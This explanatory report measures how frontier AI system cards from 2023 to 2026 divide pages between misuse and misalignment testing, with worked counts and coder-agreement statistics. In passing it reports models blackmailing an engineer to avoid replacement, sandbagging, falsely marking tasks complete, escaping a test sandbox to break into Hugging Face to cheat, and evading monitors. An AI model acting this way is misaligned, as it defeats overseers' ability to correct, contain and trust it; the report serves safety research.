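# How frontier AI testing effort divides between misuse and misalignment: what the counts show, 2023 to 2026

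## What is being divided, and what can be counted?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test them for dangers, usually before release. Much of this testing concerns either misuse, where people use a model to do harm, mainly with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Nobody publishes a full account of how specialists, computing and time are divided between the two, so anyone who wants to know has to count what is public.

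Developers test their own models, and outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, test them too. Some are government bodies, such as the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Others are private, such as Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception.

Most results reach the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and release decision. Some developers call it a "model card". Institutes and private evaluators also publish their own findings.

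### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse risk is the risk that a person using a model as a tool will cause harm. Misalignment risk is the risk of harm from a model that pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous but not misaligned, while one that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful is misaligned but perhaps not dangerous.

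The outcome people fear most from misalignment is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability such as fabricated facts. Besides misuse and misalignment, system cards describe training data, usage rules and everyday performance, so some of their pages fit neither category.

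The two risks also call for different evidence. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that misuse testing could in principle be good enough if testers were better than attackers at finding what the model can be made to do, though they thought the tests of the time fell short of that standard. They saw no such standard for misalignment, because a misaligned model might use abilities that testers failed to draw out, or underperform on purpose when it recognises a test. Scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave can catch bad behaviour, but a model's good behaviour in them is only weak evidence that it is aligned. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, an equal number of tests for each risk would not provide equal assurance.

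### Capability and propensity

A second distinction is between capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when pushed to do its best, and propensity evaluations, which test what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed at the task when it tried. A model may therefore be able to teach someone how to make a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so.

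How hard testers push a model greatly affects what they find. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

The Virology Capabilities Test asks questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, including how to find out why an experiment has failed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, gives scores of 22% for human experts, about 24% for Meta's model and about 41% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) records that frontier models have overtaken PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols. Both findings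 concern advice rather than completed laboratory work. Musheno describes a trial with 153 participants in which access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage laboratory task.

For hacking, the standard format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which testers borrowed from security training. The model receives access to a deliberately vulnerable computer system and has to get past its defences to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Scoring takes little effort and is hard to dispute, because the model either produces the text or does not.

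Autonomy evaluations are capability tests of long independent work, including AI research and self-replication. An AI research task gives the model the kind of work that a developer's own engineers do. For example, the model might get a slow program for training a small neural network, some processors and a few hours, and be scored on how much faster it makes the program run. A self-replication test checks whether a model could set up copies of itself on new machines. UK AISI ran self-replication tasks on two models in 2025 and found that both did well at obtaining computing power, but results on the other steps were more varied.

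All of these are capability evaluations. Propensity evaluations are quite different, and Bengio and colleagues describe two that testers ran on OpenAI's o3 model. In one, the model answered questions from a dangerous-capability test after learning that a high score might lead to the removal of the knowledge it was showing. This created an incentive to fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In the other, testers gave the model a list of unrealistic tasks and checked whether it would falsely mark them as complete.

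In both cases, o3 wrote in its reasoning that it suspected it was being tested. This is a serious weakness in the tests, because if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, Apollo Research had the same problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model remarked so often that it was being evaluated that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

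Developers cannot infer propensity from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that put models under pressure to use harmful tools, found that the two were largely independent and that more capable models were not inherently safer. Yet AI evaluation has focused mostly on capabilities, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). That judgement covers the entire field and may not hold for the safety testing of frontier models.

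### Why the two distinctions do not line up

Many tests measure either a capability relevant to misuse, as the virology questions do, or a propensity relevant to misalignment, as the sandbagging scenario does. Other tests do not fit this pattern.

A refusal test measures a propensity, because it checks whether a model tends to refuse requests for help with, say, a bioweapon. But its purpose is to stop misuse.

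Hacking skill is harder to assign to either misuse or misalignment, because it is useful to both a criminal and a runaway model. Bengio and colleagues count it among the abilities that could help an AI system resist attempts to shut it down. One cybersecurity evaluation, meant to measure capability, also exposed a propensity. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in this internal evaluation had exploited a previously unknown flaw, escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation.

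Autonomy is the most awkward case. An autonomy evaluation measures capability, since it shows whether a model can do long stretches of AI research or copy itself to another server. Developers run such tests largely because a model with these abilities would be harder to supervise or contain, which is a worry about loss of control. A malicious group could also put the same abilities to use. The institutions concerned have not settled on one answer:

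- Amazon's safety framework lists automated AI research among the capabilities that could cause significant public harm "if misused".
- Google's framework gives machine-learning research a heading of its own, separate from both misuse and misalignment.
- The European Union's Code of Practice places self-replication and the autonomous improvement of AI models under loss of control.
- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the word more broadly still. Its "Autonomy threat model 1" is sabotage by the model, and the evidence under that heading includes the findings of an alignment assessment.

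The alignment assessment in a system card reports propensity evaluations, which test for deception, sabotage and reward hacking (finding a shortcut that scores well without doing the task). The term "autonomy" can refer to a pure test of skill in one document and to a good deal of misalignment testing in another.

### Where the headings come from

Developers set out which dangers to test for in a published policy, called a safety framework, rather than choosing afresh for each model. The framework lists the risks the developer tracks and the capability levels that require safeguards. Typically, a developer commits to adding stronger security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Tests then have to show whether the model has reached that level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its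 members' practice, describes this sequence, in which the framework specifies the capability, the assessment looks for it, and the result informs the decision about safeguards. Whether a model is aligned is outside the account's scope.

Bengio and colleagues listed the risks that each framework covered at the end of 2025. The table sorts six developers' headings by subject. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

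| Developer | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Autonomy and control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; cyber operations (under assessment) | Autonomous AI research |
| Google | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation | Machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | None |
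| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations | Automated AI research |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons | Loss of control |

Of these six, only Google and xAI explicitly named misalignment or loss of control. Three of the others addressed it indirectly through AI research, which is a capability. The other four may still have tested for deception or sabotage, but their frameworks had no tracked category for such tests. Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, so the version in the table is already out of date. Version 3.4 has a chapter on regular risk reports and their external review.

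The EU Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, pulls these lists closer together. It is a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon are among the companies that have signed it. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted it expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, as they explain in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. Signatories must always consider four "specified systemic risks", which the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines roughly as follows:

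- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the discovery of software flaws.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.
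- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

("Systemic" has a special meaning here. Bengio and colleagues reserve the word for effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs.)

Going by the headings, three of the Code's four risks are mainly about what people might do with a model. Manipulation is less clear-cut than weapons or hacking, because a misaligned model could manipulate people on its own account. The Code separately lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of risk. Deception is on both lists, as something a model can do and as something it is inclined to do.

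These headings have spread beyond the companies that signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI with the Code's four risks. Shared headings help with counting because they make the companies' documents comparable, but they do not show how much work each company did under each heading.

### Input, output and disclosure

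"Effort" can mean the inputs to testing, its output, or its disclosure. The inputs are staff hours, money and computing. The output is the set of tests that evaluators run. Disclosure is the portion of this that somebody publishes, in a system card or a separate paper.

The Code has rules about both inputs and outputs. Signatories must give evaluation teams enough staff, computing, engineering support and time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most risks and methods. They must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. They have to publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office could therefore,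 in principle, learn far more than the public about how testing is divided.

The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of the effort behind them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated benchmarks run relatively quickly, while studies with human participants need experts and take much longer. In an expensive study of this kind, a developer may have novices work through a simulated part of a weapons project, some with the model and some without, to see how much the model helps. A list of evaluations would show that study and a multiple-choice quiz as one item each.

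Nobody can see the hours, money and computing that go into testing, so effort has to be estimated from proxies that can be counted. The most obvious proxy is the number of pages in a system card, which measures disclosure. The number of evaluations that a card reports is closer to a measure of output, though it misses tests that the developer left out. Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, indicate which dangers researchers have built tests for. The natural unit for government institutes is the publication, and for private evaluators it is the project, together with its funding source. None of these proxies measures input directly, and page counts in particular may not track it closely.

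Anyone counting pages, tests or publications needs a rule for assigning each one to a risk domain. The totals depend on that rule, because an AI research task may be counted under misalignment, counted under misuse, or left out.

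## How is a system card counted, and how much does the method change the answer?

Anyone counting a system card has to choose which documents to include, what unit to count, a rule for assigning material to risk domains (a coding rule), how to treat material that fits two domains, and what total to divide by. Each choice is easy to defend, but together they can more than double the result, so a figure such as "44% of the card is about alignment" is hard to interpret without knowing the method.

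### The choices

A system card seldom contains everything a developer has published about a model's safety. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed the safety documents of seven companies for its AI Safety Index, which grades developers' safety practices. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 pages long, and its results on deceptive alignment (the possibility that a model hides aims of its own) appeared on two of those pages. Google had described the tests in a separate 45-page paper. Anthropic had published a separate 25-page report on the safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons. Counting only cards misses both documents, and so understates Google's work on misalignment and Anthropic's on misuse.

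Pages are the easiest unit to count, but the number depends on layout. Meta's card for Llama 4 Maverick is a web page, which the Institute measured at 14.5 pages based on how a browser would print it. Counting sections avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because a section can be any length. In the card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, cyber capabilities and the alignment assessment each take up one section, although the first is 14 pages long and the second is 65.

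Counting evaluations instead requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. The tables that introduce the biology tests in the Sonnet 4.5 card list five, but the results have headings for six, because the tables omit a test of whether the model can evade DNA screening. Some of the six contain several separately scored tasks, and counting each task gives 15.

A coder can classify the material in a system card by its headings or by its content. Using headings is fast, and two coders will nearly always get the same result. Using content is slower and leaves more room for disagreement, because the coder has to read each page and decide what harm the test on it is about.

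Once the counter has assigned the units, the calculation is simple:

share of domain d = units assigned to d ÷ all units

If every unit goes to exactly one domain, with "neither" as an option, the shares add up to 100%. If a unit may go to two domains, the total exceeds 100% by the share of units counted twice, and readers can't calculate one domain's share by subtracting the others from 100%. Giving half of each such unit to each domain brings the total back to 100%, but there is rarely reason to think that a page splits evenly.

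### Claude Sonnet 4.5, page by page

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, a reader posted a count of the pages in each section of its system card, remarking that the alignment assessment was by far the longest. The page counts all match the contents page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). The only error is that the post numbers the interpretability section 7.4 instead of 7.6. That section's 26 pages describe a search for signs of misalignment in the model's internal workings.

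The table separately lists the parts of the last section, which holds the tests that Anthropic's safety framework requires. It also shows two possible coding rules. The narrow rule counts only sections whose headings plainly name one of the two risks. The broad rule also counts sections related to either risk.

| Section | Pages | Number | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract and contents | 1–4 | 4 | Neither | Neither |
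| Introduction | 5–9 | 5 | Neither | Neither |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 10–18 | 9 | Neither | Misuse |
| Honesty | 19–23 | 5 | Neither | Misalignment |
| Agentic safety | 24–30 | 7 | Neither | Misuse |
| Cyber capabilities | 31–44 | 14 | Misuse | Misuse |
| Reward hacking | 45–48 | 4 | Neither | Misalignment |
| Alignment assessment | 49–113 | 65 | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Model welfare | 114–122 | 9 | Neither | Neither |
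| Framework: process | 123 | 1 | Neither | Neither |
| Framework: biology | 124–135 | 12 | Misuse | Misuse |
| Framework: AI research | 135–146 | 12 | Neither | Misalignment |
| Framework: cyber note and closing | 147 | 1 | Neither | Neither |

The card has 147 numbered pages, but the column adds up to 148, because page 135 holds both the end of the biology results and the start of the AI research tests.

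Under the narrow rule, misuse gets 26 pages (18%) and misalignment 65 (44%). Under the broad rule, misuse gets 42 (29%) and misalignment 86 (59%). Nothing obliges a counter to be equally generous to both sides, so there are four possible ratios of misalignment pages to misuse pages:

| | Misalignment, narrow (65 pages) | Misalignment, broad (86 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, narrow (26 pages) | 2.5 | 3.3 |
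| Misuse, broad (42 pages) | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Misalignment has the higher count in every cell, but its lead ranges from one half to more than three to one, depending on the counting method.

Both rules misclassify some pages. The narrow rule leaves out the safeguards section, where Anthropic tested whether the model would refuse to help with biological weapons over a long conversation, and a test in which the model received 150 requests for malicious code. Both are misuse tests on any definition. The broad rule counts four pages on political and social bias as misuse, along with several pages on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

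Reward hacking clearly counts as misalignment, even though Anthropic gave it a separate section. The case for counting the honesty section as misalignment is weaker. One of its sample questions is how many fouls Inter committed in the 2010 Champions League final, and a model that gets this wrong is unreliable rather than misaligned.

The alignment assessment also contains misuse tests. The contents page lists the subjects of pages 65 to 69 as "cooperation with direct misuse" and "other misuse dimensions". Counting by heading puts all five pages under misalignment.

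Counting pages by content raises the misuse total to 39 (27%): the 26 on cyber and biology, five of refusal tests from the safeguards section, three on malicious coding, and the five inside the alignment assessment. The misalignment total, without those last five pages but with four more on reward hacking, is 64 (44%). The ratio of misalignment to misuse pages is then 1.6, compared with 2.5 under the narrow rule. In this card at least, headings exaggerate the gap, because Anthropic put most of its misalignment tests under one heading and spread its misuse tests over several.

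That count still leaves out the 12 pages on AI research. Anthropic's own explanation supports more than one answer. It describes skill at AI research as an early sign of greater autonomy, which could amplify both misalignment and misuse risks. But if a model becomes able to do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's commitment is to make a written case about the risks of misaligned goals, which points to misalignment. Starting from the count by content, the possible treatments give these results:

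| AI research pages go to | Misuse pages | Misalignment pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Misalignment | 39 | 76 | 1.9 |
| Misuse | 50 | 64 | 1.3 |
| Both | 50 | 76 | 1.5 |

Misuse gains 11 pages rather than 12 because page 135 already counted as misuse. In the last row, the shares are 34% for misuse, 52% for misalignment and 22% for everything else. They add up to 108% because 12 pages count twice.

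The percentage of a card devoted to alignment depends heavily on which pages are in the denominator. The 65 pages of the alignment assessment are 44% of the whole card, 50% if the front matter, introduction and welfare section are left out, and 71% of the 91 pages that the narrow rule assigns to either risk. All three figures are correct, so a writer could choose whichever makes the best headline. The ratio of pages on one risk to pages on the other doesn't depend on the denominator, so it is safer for comparing cards, which contain varying amounts of unrelated material.

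No coding rule can correct for tests that the card omits. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 was not enough of an advance to require a comprehensive assessment under its framework. It therefore left out studies of how much the model helps human participants and attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from it, and relied on comparisons with earlier models. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results. The count of 26 or 39 pages therefore understates Anthropic's misuse testing that autumn, though the card gives no way to estimate by how much.

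### Errors in published page references

Opening every document is more reliable than taking page ranges from someone else's table. The AI Safety Index is the obvious source for such ranges, because it cites the pages on which each company reports each kind of test. The Institute provides these references to help its reviewers find the evidence. A reference that is off by a page or two would still serve that purpose, but it would make a count wrong.

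The July 2025 edition gives two page ranges for the alignment assessment in the Claude 4 card, 19–48 and 22–51. Both span 30 pages, but the edition puts the length at 30 pages in one place and 29 in the other. Its ranges for biology (88–103) and autonomy (101–113) overlap by three pages.

These look like one mistake. The Institute seems to have taken some page ranges from one file of the card and some from another. The index links to both files, and its two alignment ranges differ by exactly three pages. Adding three to the page numbers in the autonomy range gives 104–116, which fits between biology, which ends on page 103, and cyber, which starts on page 116. Anyone who copied the index's ranges would count three pages twice.

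The Sonnet 4.5 card has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the late 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute cites pages 50–114 for the alignment assessment, but the original contents page lists 49–113. Its references for cyber, biology and AI research are also one page higher than in the original. The numbers differ because Anthropic inserted a changelog, dated 10 October 2025, at the front of the file, which moved everything after it back a page. The closing section, for example, moved from page 147 to page 148.

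Even the length of the card is uncertain by a page. *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a blog post about the welfare tests, gives the card's length as 148 pages. That figure could be for the revised version, or for the original plus its unnumbered cover.

A one-page shift barely matters by itself, since it changes no section's length and moves the alignment assessment from 44.2% of the card to 43.9%. Combining page ranges from two versions is a bigger problem, and this apparently happened with Claude 4. Later changes can also be substantive. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a new section on a web-browsing test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has corrections from 6 March, more than two weeks after its date of issue. Anyone reporting a count should therefore give the file's date as well as the model's name.

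The July 2026 edition has a different kind of error. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) cites pages 13–15 of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) for both AI research and misalignment, and pages 8–10 for both cyber and manipulation, although the report treats these as separate subjects. The index never cites pages 11 and 12, so at least one of the repeated ranges is probably a copying error. For misalignment in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 card, the index gives "pp." with no page numbers.

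Meta's entry raises a problem of classification rather than accuracy. The index lists Meta's misalignment tests under autonomous AI research and gives one 21-page range for both. Meta treats all of this as loss of control, including tests of coding skill, whether the model's behaviour can be monitored, and whether it would sabotage research. Anyone counting from the index would have to assign all 21 pages to one side or the other.

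### Agreement between coders

Researchers in other fields handle this sort of uncertainty by having two people code the same material separately and then measuring how far they agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who label pages at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa, the usual alternative, corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, gives the standard formula:

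κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of units the coders agree on. Pe is the proportion they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two coders label each of 100 pages as either "misalignment" or "other". Each coder uses each label 50 times, and they agree on 80 pages. Their expected chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

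Now suppose the coders are looking for biology pages, which are much rarer. Each coder labels 10 pages as biology, but none of the same ones. They still agree that 80 pages are "other", so raw agreement is 80%, as in the first case. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

Raw percentage agreement overstates the reliability of real coders too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. Raw agreement was higher than kappa by an average of 10 points on one benchmark and 39 on another.

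Kappa can also understate agreement when nearly every unit has the same label, because chance agreement is then close to 1 and a handful of disagreements can pull kappa down to zero. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, one automated judge had a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one kind of violation, but just below zero on two others that rarely occurred. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, attributes its low values to the same effect. This matters for system cards because some topics take up few pages, such as biology, which accounts for only 8% of the pages in the Sonnet 4.5 card.

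One response is to report a second statistic alongside kappa. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where pairs of scientists judged 908 comments on research papers, also reports Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to rare labels. But AC1 can be misleadingly high. In the biology example above, it is about 0.76 even though the two coders never found the same page. Publishing the full table of which labels each coder assigned would be more informative than either number.

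Few counts of AI safety testing publish any measure of agreement:

- *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which sorts benchmark questions by the risks in the EU Code of Practice, reports kappa between a language model and human experts (0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities).
- *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scores reports by developers and outsiders on seven categories. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that suits ordered scores and changing pairs of coders. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published with a model and 0.83 for later ones, and the coders gave identical scores in 85% of cases.
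- *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, and its abstract gives no measure of agreement.
- The AI Safety Index averages the grades of its expert reviewers and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate one.

Only one reader counted the Sonnet 4.5 card. That is a small problem for a count by headings, which anyone can check against the contents page, but it would be a serious problem for a count by content.

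Agreement between coders also doesn't show that their rule is a good one. Two people who both apply the narrow rule to the Sonnet 4.5 card will have a kappa of 1 and a ratio of 2.5, but both will have missed the refusal tests for biological weapons. Kappa is also not very sensitive to the choice of rule. If one coder used the narrow rule and the other used the broad rule, with page 135 counted as misuse, they would agree on 111 of the 147 pages and have a kappa of 0.62. Researchers conventionally call anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, yet one coder would assign 44% of the card to misalignment and the other 58%.

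## How have the pages of system cards been divided since 2023?

Anthropic's system cards have devoted more pages to misalignment than to biology and cyber combined since May 2025, when the Claude Opus 4 card included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Meta still gave more pages to misuse. OpenAI's cards have since moved towards Anthropic's pattern, though how far depends on whether tests of monitoring count as misalignment. Cards have become much longer, but the number of pages on misalignment has not always increased.

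### Before May 2025

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about 60 pages long and briefly covered many subjects, including disinformation, privacy, weapons, cybersecurity and economic effects. The part that came closest to covering misalignment was a short section on "risky emergent behaviors". It described a capability test in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources.

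A year later, Anthropic's card for the Claude 3 models also reported capability tests, covering biology, cyber and autonomous replication. Propensity tests had appeared by December 2024, when OpenAI's card for o1 included Apollo Research's tests of whether the model would scheme against its developers, for instance by trying to switch off an oversight mechanism. OpenAI reported these among the findings of outside testers. Counting pages by heading would assign almost none to misalignment in any of these cards, although testers were already looking for it.

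### The Claude Opus 4 card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a single system card. The alignment assessment takes up 30 pages, and Anthropic notes in the abstract that it was including one "for the first time". The card has 16 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 12 on autonomy and six on cyber.

Anthropic's safety framework required comprehensive testing for only those three shorter subjects, yet misalignment received more pages than any of them.

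Seven pages of the assessment concern deception, hidden goals and self-preservation. In the best-known test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic also looked for signs that the model had tried to copy itself out of Anthropic's control, and reported on scenarios run by an outside team.

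The remaining pages cover a wide range of subjects:

- Sandbagging, and whether the model can tell that it is being tested (two pages).
- Whether the model's written reasoning reflects how it really reached an answer (two pages).
- "High-agency behavior", where the model takes drastic steps that nobody asked for, along with a short note on the values it expresses in ordinary use (two pages).
- The ability to sabotage work without anyone noticing (one page).
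- Automated audits, in which another AI system probes the model's behaviour across many situations (three pages).
- A testing exercise open to the whole company, and a review of how the model behaved during training (three pages).

Four pages of the assessment are really about misuse. Three cover how the model is too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever deploys it, and one covers techniques for getting round its refusals. Without these pages, the assessment would still be longer than the section on any other danger.

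A separate section on reward hacking adds 13 pages, which brings the misalignment total to 43. This section isn't all testing either, since five of its pages analyse reward hacking in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and advise users on how to write instructions that reduce it.

Anthropic's disclosures clearly changed with this card, but its testing may have changed less, because a company can run tests for years before it publishes a section about them.

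### Pages by domain in 2025 and 2026

The table starts with Opus 4 and applies one coding rule to every card. Each page goes to the domain named by its section heading:

- **Biology and chemistry** includes the few pages on radiological and nuclear risks.
- **Cyber** is the section on hacking, including any tests of cyber safeguards inside it.
- **Autonomy** covers AI research, self-improvement and similar capability tests.
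- **Misalignment** covers alignment assessments, reward hacking, sandbagging, and whether people or software can monitor a model for bad behaviour.

The rule leaves out general refusal tests and separate chapters on safeguards. A page that two sections share is counted in the later one, so Sonnet 4.5's card has 11 pages on biology here, compared with 12 in the earlier breakdown. Autonomy has its own column, which avoids classifying it as misuse or misalignment.

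| Model | Date of card | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Autonomy | Misalignment | Misalignment pages per misuse page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16 | 6 | 12 | 43 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 69 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | First half of 2026 | 19 | 16 | 21, with misalignment | See autonomy | 0.6 at most |
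| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 52 | 1.7 |

In the last column, "misuse" means biology and chemistry plus cyber. The rows for GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark use page ranges from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, and the other rows use the cards' own contents pages. The index has some wrong page references, so those two rows are less reliable.

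### Differences between developers

All three Anthropic cards have more pages on misalignment than on biology and cyber combined. The gap was largest in September 2025, in Sonnet 4.5's card. It had shrunk a year later, in Fable 5.1's card, which had 17 fewer pages on misalignment and five more on misuse.

The makeup of Anthropic's alignment assessment has changed too. Automated audits took up three pages in the Opus 4 card and 18 in the Fable 5.1 card. The Fable 5.1 card also has seven pages on a review of the model's training data, including signs that the model was thinking about how it would be graded. Another eight pages cover abilities that would help a model evade safeguards, such as completing a hidden side task without detection. These eight pages measure capabilities, although they appear in the alignment assessment.

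OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has 13 pages on biology and cyber and nine on misalignment. By July the gap had almost closed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has 11 pages each on biology and chemistry, on cyber, and on AI self-improvement, and 20 on misalignment.

Seventeen of those 20 pages are in a chapter on alignment. Five describe "deployment simulation", in which OpenAI takes past conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and uses the results to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. Seven cover the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI tested whether a monitor reading this reasoning would detect bad behaviour, and whether the model could control what it wrote there. Most of the other pages are on "metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how others are testing or grading it.

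The remaining three pages are in the chapter on OpenAI's safety framework, under "research categories", which the framework does not formally track. They consist largely of results from UK AISI and Apollo Research. The sections on the tracked categories contain 33 pages on capabilities and nothing on misalignment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, has a very different balance, with 23 pages on alignment followed by 28 on monitorability. Misuse would keep its lead only if biology and cyber together filled more than 51 pages, over twice as many as in July.

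The size of the change depends on whether monitorability counts as misalignment. Under the coding rule it does, because reading a model's reasoning is mainly a way to catch the model misbehaving on its own. OpenAI's misalignment pages rose from 20 to 51 between July and September under that rule, or from about 12 to 23 without the pages on monitoring. If biology and cyber stayed at their July length of 22 pages, misalignment would have more than twice as many pages as misuse with the monitoring pages included, and almost the same number without them.

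Several of the new alignment tests check whether the model obeys limits. One tests whether it respects warnings. Another gives it hacking problems that are hard to solve honestly and includes a tempting shortcut, called a "honeypot". This resembles the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face looking for ways to cheat. Twelve pages cover monitor evasion alone, more than OpenAI gave to all of misalignment in the GPT-5.5 card.

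Meta devotes more pages to misuse than to misalignment, with 35 on biology, chemistry and cyber and 21 on loss of control. Some of those 21 cover tests of coding skill rather than misalignment. Loss of control is a recent addition for Meta, whose safety framework had no heading for autonomy or control at the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute now counts the company's provisions on loss of control among the industry's "constructive attempts", although its reviewers judged all such attempts inadequate.

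xAI's documents follow the division between misuse and misalignment more closely than anyone else's. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the two main categories of risk are malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives each of them a section on the model's behaviour, then adds a section on capabilities that covers CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. All three of those capability headings mainly concern what people might do with the model. By headings alone, then, the card leans towards misuse, even though malicious use and loss of control appear side by side in the introduction.

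Google is the hardest company to classify because its model cards are not meant to contain all its safety results. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes them as "simple, structured overviews", and the company publishes its framework tests separately. For Gemini 3 Pro, the index lists doubtful page ranges of three pages each for cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, so readers cannot tell which subject gets the most space. The ranges suggest that Google gives each of these subjects far less space than Anthropic gives misalignment.

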